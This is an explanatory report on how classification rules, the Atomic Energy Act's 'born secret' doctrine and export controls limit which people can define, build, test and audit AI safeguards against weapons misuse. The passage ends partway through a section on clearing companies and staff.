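# How Secrecy Classification Rules Shape Who Can Build Defenses Against AI Misuse

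## Why a defense against misuse can depend on secret knowledge

Secrecy classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret, which limits who may read it. Governments created classification rules to keep military and nuclear knowledge from enemies, but the rules now also affect people who try to stop AI models from helping anyone build a weapon. Engineers need a description of what a model must not help with to build a safeguard for it. For nuclear weapons and some other hazards, the best description is classified, and most engineers who write safeguards are not allowed to read it.

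A company that sells a chatbot wants it to explain clearly to a student how a reactor keeps a chain reaction steady, but to refuse someone who is designing a bomb. Both users draw on the same physics, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed out when it announced a nuclear safeguard in August 2025. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes telling a legitimate researcher from a dangerous one as "tricky". Weapons scientists in government laboratories know best which questions matter, but the law forbids them to explain this to the company.

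An engineer working only from textbooks can still write a rule for which questions a chatbot should refuse. If the rule is too broad, the chatbot will refuse ordinary coursework, and if it is too narrow, the chatbot will answer some harmless-looking question whose answer would help a weapons designer. The engineer may never learn which mistake the company has made, because the people who could check the rule may not be allowed to comment on it.

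Anthropic described the hardest part of its project with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, as bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private firm. The NNSA had to keep certain information secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the experts could not simply read real conversations and flag the harmful ones. Instead, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs in a form it could share.

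### How a safeguard uses a description of the harm

Developers have four main tools here, and each needs the description at a different point.

The earliest defense against misuse is filtering the training data. Before training a model on a vast collection of text, the developer can run a program that scores each document for dangerous content and removes those that score too high. Somebody has to define what counts as dangerous, and a crude definition removes useful material too. For example, a filter that drops everything about neutrons leaves a model that cannot teach reactor physics.

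In refusal training, which comes later, the developer pairs sample requests with the answers it wants, including refusals, and adjusts the model until its own answers resemble the samples. Human graders or other models may also score new answers against written rules. The samples and rules describe the harm to be prevented. If they are vague, the model tends to refuse requests that contain alarming words, which are a poor guide to whether an answer would help someone do harm.

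A misuse classifier is a separate AI tool that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, much as a spam filter labels email. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic combines classifiers that block worrying uses in real time with more powerful ones that work offline and look for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). It also gives some users access to models whose output these tools do not restrict. Builders train a misuse classifier on labelled examples or give it a list of signs to look for, so the people who write the labels or the list decide what counts as harmful.

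Even red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce harmful output, requires specialist knowledge, because testers have to judge what the model produces. A tester without the right training would struggle to tell a correct answer about weapons from a confident wrong one, and the correct answer is far more dangerous.

Builders measure a misuse classifier by its detection rate, which is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless ones it flags. Both rates can look excellent even when the classifier is nearly useless, because harmful conversations are so rare. In an invented example, 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 95 harmful conversations and misses 5, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than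 one in a hundred of its flags is correct.

Builders can trade false alarms for missed misuse, or the reverse, by moving the threshold, the score above which the tool flags a conversation. To reduce both, they usually need a more precise description of the harm or a more capable model to apply it. They also need someone who knows the correct label for each test conversation to count either kind of mistake, and that person may again have to know the secret.

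### Who may mark information as secret

Presidential executive orders govern almost all of the U.S. secrecy system, and nuclear weapons information is the most notable exception, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, published in September 2026. Congress covered that information in the Atomic Energy Act, which calls it Restricted Data and makes it secret from the moment anyone creates it.

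For everything else, Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, set out three levels. They depend on the harm to national security that an official can reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure. Confidential information would cause damage, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information exceptionally grave damage. In each case the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. (With a capital letter, "Secret" is the middle level. Without one, it covers all three.)

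An official may mark information only if four conditions hold:

- the official has the authority to make the decision;
- the government owns the information, controls it, or produced it or had it produced;
- the information belongs to one of eight listed categories, among them weapons of mass destruction and scientific matters relating to national security;
- the official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause describable damage.

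Because this order applies only to information under government control, an AI company that works out something dangerous with no government involvement has not created a secret under it, though it may have done so under the Atomic Energy Act if the subject is nuclear.

Several other rules in the order favor openness. Officials who have significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified must leave it unclassified, and those who doubt the level must choose the lower one. They may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security. However, they may classify a compilation of individually public facts if it reveals a new connection that itself meets the standard for classification. A careful list of what a model should refuse is such a compilation if the government writes or commissions it.

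Only a few people can make an original decision to classify information: the president, the vice president, agency heads whom the president designates, and officials who receive the authority in writing. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 such delegations, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) by the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system.

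Many more people apply markings that someone else has decided on. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarizes secret information must carry its marking into the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derived ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Safeguards can become secret through the same rule. If a weapons scientist condenses a secret report into twenty warning signs for a misuse classifier, the list starts out with the report's marking, even if most of the signs look unremarkable.

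People who mark new documents based on earlier classification decisions work from written guides, and the guides are often poor. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine of them in fiscal 2024 and found deficiencies in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the reader. Inspectors also found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they reviewed. None of the nine guides came from the Energy Department, so these figures are weak evidence about nuclear secrets. But they suggest that an official who wants to help someone build a safeguard may have trouble finding out exactly which detail is secret, and why.

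Waiting for secrets to expire will not help much either. The order initially limits most secrecy to 10 years, or up to 25 for sensitive material, but it exempts key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from that limit. A secret fact that leaks onto a website does not automatically stop being secret, so a scientist who knows it is true still may not confirm it to a company.

### Who may read it

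To read information at any of the three levels, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. A clearance is an official finding that the government may trust a person (or, in another form, a company site) with secrets. A need to know means that the person's task requires that particular information. A clearance gives no access without a need to know, so a physicist who leaves a weapons laboratory for an AI company cannot keep reading whatever seems useful to the company's safeguards.

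Agency heads can make an exception in an emergency, when disclosure is necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. They must then disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. The exception suits a crisis better than the months of routine work needed to build a misuse classifier.

Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, traces the need-to-know principle to the civilian scientists who organized US defense research in 1940. They limited each person to the secret information needed for their own task, largely to persuade the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Their secretary later judged such rigid limits unnecessary, but thought they had probably made the services more willing to share information. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, then turned the practice into two rules. A person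 had to need the information for the job, and could have only as much of it as the job required.

AI companies that want access to government secrets are in a similar position to those scientists. They can win trust by accepting tight limits, but may later find that the limits were too tight for them to do the work.

### The tier below secrecy

A large amount of government information is not classified but still can't be shared with everyone. This controlled unclassified information covers material that the government creates or holds, or that others create or hold on its behalf, where a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protection or limits on sharing. Agencies used to have their own labels and rules for it, which made it hard to pass documents from one agency to another. The program to replace those labels and rules has moved slowly. By the end of fiscal 2024, half of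 the agencies that the Information Security Oversight Office tracks had a finished policy, and 41% had finished protecting their information systems.

This tier matters for safeguards because secret descriptions would naturally end up there after officials rewrite them for outsiders. The builders then need no clearance, but they still cannot publish what they receive, and they must protect it. Those protection duties are growing. In June 2026 the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed extending them to also cover contractors of civilian agencies, not only defense contractors, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Clark Hill's *New ISOO Guidance Requires Clearer Contract Direction on CUI* (2026) reports that in September the oversight office told agencies to put specific instructions on marking and protection into every contract that requires access to this kind of information.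 A small safety group might find these duties nearly as discouraging as a clearance, since it would need secure systems and somebody to run them.

In July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to let it withhold controlled unclassified information from people who request records, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*. If Congress agrees, outsiders will find it harder to learn what a defense agency has told an AI company to block.

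### The British arrangement

The United Kingdom also has three tiers, but they start lower, because the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024) classifies all government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Most of it is OFFICIAL. The policy is administrative and operates within existing law, with no statute of its own. Staff need only a pre-employment check for OFFICIAL material, not national security vetting. Regular access to SECRET material requires a fuller vetting called a Security Check, and regular access to TOP SECRET material requires Developed Vetting, the most demanding level.

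More sensitive OFFICIAL material is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, the nearest British counterpart to controlled unclassified information. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *NISR 2003 Classification Policy* places what it terms sensitive nuclear information in this group, with added measures to enforce need to know. A British safeguard builder might therefore see some useful nuclear information after modest checks, though we can infer little from this about access to weapon designs.

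The British policy also pairs need to know with a "need to share". Someone who holds information may share it beyond the original circle if they judge that doing so would create value, the recipient has a legitimate use for it, and the proper controls still apply. This gives officials a recognized reason to help an outside builder. It would not let a British official pass on an American secret, because the Cabinet Office tells staff to enforce need to know strictly for information from international partners.

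### Four roles

Defending against misuse requires defining the harm and then building, testing and auditing a safeguard. For nuclear weapons, government scientists and officials define the harm because they have the knowledge. AI companies build the safeguard because they have the models and users' conversations with them. Testers can come from the government, the companies or elsewhere. An auditor checks whether the safeguard does what the others claim, on behalf of people who cannot check for themselves.

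Builders, testers and auditors of a defense need different amounts of secret knowledge. A builder can perhaps manage with a list of warning signs. A tester who grades a model's answers needs deeper knowledge to recognize a correct one. An auditor checking the quality of the list has to compare it with the secret information it came from, and so may need as much access as anyone. Yet an auditor who is independent of both the government and the company is likely to start with the least access.

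One organization can also fill several roles. By Anthropic's account, NNSA staff red teamed Claude, wrote the warning signs and then checked the resulting labels. This is efficient because the experts checking the labels know what the signs were meant to capture, but they may also miss anything they overlooked when writing the signs.

### Two ways to be wrong about secrecy

Officials who decide how much to tell a builder can err by saying too much or too little. Saying too much helps an attacker, because a detailed account of what a misuse classifier looks for also reveals which subjects matter and what the classifier does not cover.

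The best historical example of useful secrecy comes from 1940. American physicists measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, but they chose not to publish. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently had its scientists seen the American result. This is a guess, and it depends on a German mistake that nobody in America could have counted on. Still, the example shows how valuable it can be to withhold a single number when the other side has made a mistake.

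Withholding too much information weakens the defense, and the Manhattan Project offers examples. Quist reports that strict need-to-know rules caused a significant delay in at least one instance. They also allegedly brought the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, which separated uranium, close to an accidental chain reaction. The allegation is plausible because people who handle a hazard without knowing what makes it hazardous can't reliably avoid it. An engineer writing a nuclear filter from textbooks has much the same problem.

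More recent complaints concern intelligence. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a public panel in November 2025 where board members and the head of the oversight office discussed how chronic excessive secrecy hinders fast, effective sharing. The board is an official advisory body that exists to promote public access, so its concern is unsurprising, and its report doesn't measure the harm. Such harm is harder to investigate than a leak because a safeguard that fails for lack of information may look like an ordinary engineering failure.

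To decide whether to disclose secret information to someone building a safeguard, an official would want to know how much an attacker could learn from it and how much it would improve the safeguard. The official can estimate what an attacker could learn but usually knows little about how the safeguard works. The builder can estimate the improvement only after seeing the information, and secrecy rules restrict what the two can discuss.

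## Finding out which secrecy rules apply

Before a developer builds a safeguard, its lawyers need to know whether the information the safeguard relies on is legally secret, and whether the model's own answers might be secret too. Even a company that has never received a government document can own a model that produces something the company is not allowed to share. Whether information is secret depends mostly on its subject. Nuclear weapons have their own statute. For biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, secrecy law covers much less, and more of the restrictions come from export controls.

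### The Atomic Energy Acts

Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and replaced it in 1954. The first Act moved responsibility for atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian commission but kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information. During the war, those controls had covered many employees of private companies and universities, which was new in the United States. Quist thinks this experience made peacetime secrecy easier for scientists to accept. When he wrote, the two Acts were the only US statutes that set up a program to restrict the spread of information.

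The 1954 Act is still in force, and the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of federal agencies, repeats its definition of Restricted Data. The term covers all data about:

- how to design, manufacture or use atomic weapons;
- how to produce special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- how to use that material to produce energy.

Data leave the category only when officials declassify them or move them to another one. (One such category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still secret despite its name and mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons.) The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or where they came from, so it covers private work as well as the government's. Lawyers call such information born secret, because it needs no official decision to become secret.

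Taken literally, the definition would make a textbook on nuclear power stations secret. The Energy Department's regulations narrow it by requiring that officials reasonably expect the information's release to cause undue risk to the country's defense and security. The director of the department's Office of Classification applies this test to new information, considering, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from it. If there is significant doubt, the director must not make it secret. Officials also must not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

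The regulations include two lists that give a safeguard builder a rough guide to what is secret. Officials presume that detailed designs of nuclear explosives and details of critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret. They presume that basic science, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of production processes are open, though they leave uranium enrichment technology off the open list. A student's question about reactor physics therefore almost certainly concerns open information. Questions that fall between general description and detailed design or process information are harder for a misuse classifier, and the public lists do not show where officials draw the line.

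### When the secret comes from a private person

The regulations apply to any person who generates information that might be Restricted Data, and "person" includes companies and universities. New information that fits the definition is presumed secret until the director decides. But according to the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information that private people generate without government involvement. They must do so in writing, cannot delegate the decision, and must then announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, though the announcement need not reveal any details.

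The regulations do not settle when a detailed passage on weapon design becomes secret if a company's model writes it without government help. Under the definition and the presumption, the passage is secret at once, but under the special rule, it seems to become secret only when the Secretary or the deputy signs a decision. A cautious company would secure the passage immediately, while a company defending itself in court would argue that the passage was not secret because no decision had been signed.

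Anyone who wants to release a document that may contain Restricted Data must first have the Energy Department review it. Until then, the holder must protect it at the highest level of secrecy it might need. The duty applies even to documents based on published sources because, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, the open literature may contain information that is still secret. An AI company without approved storage would find it hard to protect documents this way.

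A company can write to the director with a question about the rules, and the director will try to answer within 60 days. Anyone may also propose that the department declassify something, but only people who already have access to the secrets can bring a formal challenge, which comes with deadlines and a right of appeal. General questions about the rules are easy to ask, but a letter that quotes a passage the company is unsure about may itself contain Restricted Data. A company asking how the rules apply to its own model may therefore need secure handling that it does not have.

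The Department of Energy also has a formal "no comment" policy on possible secrets already in print. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), published by the department, explains that commenting on them can itself damage national security. A pattern of silence can also reveal what is secret. Quist reports that a Russian expert noticed that American journals printed few articles about the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

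The regulations may expire. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) sets expiration dates for many of the department's rules, which the department can extend by at most five years at a time. It was due to take effect on July 13, 2026, unless objections led the department to withdraw it. PolicyRisk's *DOE Rules Will Self-Destruct Unless Renewed Every Five Years* lists the nuclear secrecy regulations among those with a five-year limit, which would run out in July 2031. If they lapsed, the Act would remain in force, but without these procedures for applying it.

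### The magazine and the student

The best-known test of the Act came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an explanation of how to build a hydrogen bomb. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and had pieced the explanation together from publicly available material. *AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, recounts how the government sued to stop publication. The government accepted that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained together certain concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction, which temporarily blocks an action while a case continues.

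Later in 1979 a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped its suit, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can use the Act to silence a writer who had no access to secret documents. Both government lawyers and publishers can cite the case, since the government won the order but the article was published anyway. The case also showed that an injunction against one publisher doesn't stop other people from working with the same sources.

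Three years earlier, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, had designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, because even an average physics student could design a bomb. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. An unbuilt design is weak evidence that the weapon would work, but it did not have to work to attract the government's attention. Secrecy rules also do nothing to secure plutonium, which was Phillips's concern.

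### Can a model's answer be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson apply this history to language models. Like Morland, a model can combine scattered public facts into an explanation that no single source contains. They argue that if the result includes instructions for a nuclear weapon, it may well communicate Restricted Data in violation of the Act, even when every source was public. The Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could then subpoena the developer in order to examine the model's outputs. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction against anyone about to violate the Act.

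Zhang and Henderson treat open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as a harder case. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter a model that other people run on their own machines. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, the model, or at least the weights that hold the secrets, may have been born secret when training encoded them. If the developer could not separate those weights from the rest, the whole file would be restricted, and a developer that had already released it could not take it back.

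The Act's criminal penalties apply to someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that somebody will use the data to injure it. A company selling a chatbot doesn't intend that injury, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company had reason to believe it would happen. Zhang and Henderson think this might not be difficult. In the *Progressive* case, the judge appeared to assume the publisher had reason to believe this once the government had shown that the information could do harm. Zhang and Henderson add that AI companies have publicly predicted such dangers, and quote an October 2024 warning from Anthropic that models were substantially closer to posing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

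That argument extends a weak precedent. The judge was deciding on a temporary order in a civil case, whereas a criminal jury would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A company could also answer that it predicted the general danger and added safeguards, so it had reason to believe its product would not cause this harm. That answer would be weaker if the company had released open weights after its own tests produced weapon designs.

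The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to an injunction. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a hypothetical scheme, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, to make AI research secret. They conclude that courts would treat it as a classic prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government can show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A complete weapon design might meet that test, but fragments of one given to a single user probably would not.

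Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to cover a model's algorithms and the text people write with it, but probably not its weights. They also think courts would scrutinize a licensing scheme for releasing models less strictly than a ban on publishing research. The main case on software, *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, concerned an encryption program whose author needed an export license to publish it. A district court sided with the author, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent. If Mark and Scher are right, the government would have a better chance of blocking an open-weight release than of suppressing a paper about the same model.

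Zhang and Henderson's argument is strongest for an open-weight model that reliably produces detailed designs, and much weaker for a filtered chatbot that occasionally reveals restricted information. Even for the chatbot, the law is uncertain enough that a company's lawyers have to plan for a suit the government might lose, and a small developer may not be able to afford to defend itself in a case it would win. Zhang and Henderson point out that private conversations with officials might work for a handful of large companies, but smaller developers need a clear public process. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance on testing. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct the secrets.

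The Act may also limit who can write safety rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties from nuclear or other weapons, but the bill did not become law. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already leave states no room to regulate nuclear information, in which case courts could strike down the nuclear part of a state's rules.

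### Export controls on everything else

Outside the nuclear field, information is not normally secret from the moment it is created, because Obama's Executive Order 13526 covers only government information. If an agency finds a flaw in widely used software and keeps it for its own operations, it may be able to classify the finding, but a company that finds the same flaw on its own does not hold classified information. A private laboratory's work on a pathogen or a toxic chemical is likewise not classified.

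Export controls fill part of the gap. They mostly regulate who may receive information and leave the owner free to hold it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military technology, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that the EAR cover proprietary information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, while the ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. Both exempt information that is generally available to the public, which would generally not include a company's confidential test results.

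Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. If a tester in Washington sends controlled results to a British colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to the United Kingdom because of the colleague's nationality. An American engineer who lawfully holds a file could therefore commit a violation by showing it to a foreign colleague at the next desk.

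The controls also cover unlisted items. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that for more than 30 years the EAR have barred anyone from exporting any US technology they know would support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Americans also may not support such weapons, even with foreign technology.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that export control rules already cover what a chatbot writes. The legal definitions depend on what the information is for, whether a human engineer or a model produced it. On this reading, the exporter is usually the company that built and runs the model, since it controls who gets access. Civil violations carry strict liability, so the company could be responsible even if a user tricked the model into answering.

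The exemption for public information covers less than one might expect. A model trained on public documents can combine them into something that none of them contains, as Morland did. Under the ITAR, information is public only if it was released through certain channels, such as bookshops, libraries and some university research. Not every website qualifies, and a private answer to one user isn't a publication.

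The Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, tested models from four leading US developers with the help of a former government export specialist. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR-controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get past safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that models can write controlled kinds of text but gives little evidence of how useful that text would be. The institute withheld the categories to avoid giving anyone a guide.

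A company can't easily comply by filtering. An expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, and the decision also depends on the reader's nationality and location, both of which users can fake. Blocking every controlled subject would severely limit the model's usefulness for ordinary work in aerospace, manufacturing and computing. Just Security's article therefore asks the agencies for guidance that focuses on the most dangerous technologies and doesn't demand perfect compliance.

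Safeguard builders face a similar problem with their training data. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that a dataset derived from controlled defense systems may itself be controlled technical data. Labelled examples that teach a misuse classifier to recognize missile design could fall under the same rule as the design work the classifier is meant to stop. The Commerce Department can also tell a particular company by letter that it needs a license for a particular product. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the growing use of such letters and notes that export controls were applied to Anthropic's latest frontier model in June 2026.

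### Creating a secret by testing for it

A developer that wants to know whether its model can help with a nuclear weapon has to test it with questions about nuclear weapons. If the model answers well, the red team may have created Restricted Data. The company would then have to protect the answers and could not release them without government review. Employees without clearances would already have read them, and copies may also be in logs, backups and the test report.

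The testers may not know that any of this has happened. An uncleared physicist can judge whether an answer looks plausible, but cannot compare it with the secret designs. It is unclear whether a confident wrong answer counts as Restricted Data. It concerns weapon design, so it fits the statutory definition, but releasing it might cause no undue risk. The Energy Department could tell the company whether the answer needs protection, but saying that it doesn't would also reveal information.

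Export law causes similar trouble in biology. Bloomfield and colleagues write that many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign nationals, so one round of testing can involve several deemed exports. A Canadian who writes test prompts, a British employee who receives the protocol and a European academic who reads the report might each need authorization, possibly from different agencies. A license can take a month or more, but companies under competitive pressure want the tests done in weeks. These companies can wait, limit the work to US citizens or take the legal risk.

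The burden depends on which rules apply. Under the EAR, companies can share certain biological technology without a license with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Under the ITAR, companies need authorization to share controlled information on biological agents with almost any foreigner, including nationals of close allies. The agencies that administer these rules can both issue authorizations that last several years, which would help a large company with a stable team more than a small group that brings in experts for one project.

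The EAR forbid American testers to perform any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing should not count as such a service, but the Commerce Department has not explicitly confirmed this. In an October 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI complained about export controls and asked for general authorization to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

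It is unclear how much these rules discourage testing. OpenAI's complaint shows that at least one large developer finds them a nuisance, but a company has an interest in lighter regulation. Two of the three people who wrote the biosecurity article also work at the Law Reform Institute, which ran the tests described in the Just Security article, so the two articles are not independent evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also give a company a reason to find out what information its model can produce, since it could be liable for the model's output to foreigners.

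Nuclear law may give developers the opposite incentive. If a developer's own warnings can help prove that it had "reason to believe" in the danger, a developer that tests and reports creates evidence that could be used against it, while one that doesn't test is less exposed. Companies can reduce this risk by testing together with the government, as Anthropic did with the NNSA, but only if the government is willing to take part.

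For foreign staff, Just Security's article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use. Under such a plan, a company logs what people ask its internal models, screens the staff who use them, restricts access and trains everyone in the rules. This would deal with much of the export problem, but it would not make anyone eligible to read Restricted Data.

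### When harmless pieces become secret together

Under the nuclear regulations, as under the executive order, a list of test questions or warning signs may be secret even if every item on it is public. The regulations distinguish two ways this can happen. In secrecy by association, a few public facts combine into one secret statement. In secrecy by compilation, a large number of often similar facts becomes sensitive because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete.

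A dispute over weapons-test reports shows how far officials may take this reasoning now that AI can do the compiling. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon's independent testing office removed from its website the links to 25 years of annual reports on how well new weapons perform in tests. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Readers now need a military access card, which requires a background check.

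The reports were all unclassified, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross stressed in a letter released in August (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The law requires the testing office to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no distribution controls. Another statute requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The Pentagon thus treated the collection as sensitive without saying that it had become legally secret.

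Its worry is reasonable in principle, because a model can now read 25 years of reports and connect the weaknesses in them in an afternoon, a job that once took a person months. But removing the files was a poor defense. POGO found that many were still on the same website on August 17 for anyone who knew the address, and it has since put copies in its own archive. A foreign intelligence service had 25 years to download them. The removal was most likely to cut off members of the public who did not know where to look.

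Critics suspect another motive. The Pentagon had already cut the office's authorized civilian staff from 126 to 30. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" that the cuts came before a proposal for a large increase in military spending. The suspicion doesn't prove that the security argument was insincere, but it shows why compilation is hard to check from outside. An official can apply the argument to almost any large set of public documents and cannot easily show the dangerous connection without disclosing it.

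A safeguard builder who gathers public material on one hazard should expect the same argument. For nuclear weapons, the collection might be Restricted Data even if the builder never dealt with the government. In other fields, a builder who accepts a government contract may lose freedom that an independent builder keeps. A list that officials supply may instead fall under *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), the White House order that set up controls for information below the classified level.

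### What a builder without clearance may hold

The table shows the rules that usually apply under US law. A contract, a nondisclosure agreement or an order to a particular company can add limits.

| Domain | Governing rule | Who decides | What an uncleared builder may lawfully hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design and details of producing nuclear material | Atomic Energy Act and Energy Department regulations | The director of the Office of Classification; for private information, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy | Declassified information. The builder must protect anything that may be Restricted Data and have it reviewed before release |
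| Basic physics and civilian reactors, except enrichment technology | The same regulations, with a presumption of openness | The director, where there is doubt | Nearly all ordinary scientific and engineering material |
| Biology and chemistry | Executive Order 13526 for government information; export controls on technical data | Authorized officials for secrecy; the Commerce or State Department for exports | Published work and its own findings, though sharing unpublished methods with foreign nationals may need a license |
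| Missiles, radar and other military technology | Executive Order 13526 for government information; mainly the ITAR for private technical data | Authorized officials for secrecy; the State Department for exports | Its own technical data, though sharing them with foreign nationals generally needs authorization |
| Cyberattacks | Executive Order 13526 for government information; export controls where they apply | Authorized officials for secrecy; the Commerce or State Department for exports | Published flaws and those it finds itself |
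| Controlled unclassified information on any subject | The 2010 executive order, other laws and contract terms | The agency responsible for the information | Whatever the agency shares with it, under the required protections |

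## Getting people, buildings and computers cleared

To read classified hazard information, a company has to join the National Industrial Security Program, the US government's system for sharing secrets with private firms. Its rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)*. For most agencies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, decides which companies get in. DCSA covers an estimated 90% to 95% of classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Energy Department oversees contractors who work with its nuclear secrets and grants its own clearances.

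A company needs a sponsor, a facility clearance, a review of its foreign ties, and clearances for individual staff. If it wants to store classified information on its premises, it also needs an approved room and an approved computer system. Some of these steps can run at the same time.

### The sponsor and the facility clearance

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* bars a company from applying for its own facility clearance, which covers a company rather than a person. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the company must need access to classified information to meet a legitimate requirement of the US or a foreign government. Sponsorship can begin as early as the bidding stage if bidders need classified information to compete.

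The company must also be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest business dealings. No cleared company, including a safety firm, may use its clearance in advertising.

Officials can grant an interim clearance at their discretion while they finish their checks. They can also grant a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract if the sponsoring agency describes a compelling need and formally accepts the risk. A limited clearance might suit a small firm that helps with a misuse classifier for a single hazard. But DCSA confirms such a clearance only to the agency that requested it, so the firm could not easily use it to get work elsewhere.

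In a June plan, DCSA (2026) set a goal of vetting companies and their foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the paperwork in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. It is unclear how close the agency is to this goal. In March it was still drafting a handbook meant to reduce the number of sponsorship applications it has to reject.

### Foreign owners and partners

Officials refuse a company a clearance if it is under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that giving it access would be against the national interest. Companies must disclose their foreign ties on a standard form. In March 2026, industry representatives complained about a new version of this form at a meeting of officials and cleared contractors, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). They said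 one question asks about agreements with foreign persons in such broad terms that companies spend months gathering details of irrelevant commercial deals. Companies must also report significant changes within 30 days.

An AI developer with foreign investors and customers in many countries would have a lot to disclose. If officials think they can manage the foreign influence, they may require a security agreement that limits what the foreign owner can see and control. DCSA aims to put such measures in place within an average of 45 days.

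Getting access to Restricted Data can take longer. ISOO explains that a company with this kind of agreement must wait for the agency that controls the Restricted Data to consent, even if the company is already allowed to read some other categories of secrets.

### Investigating individuals

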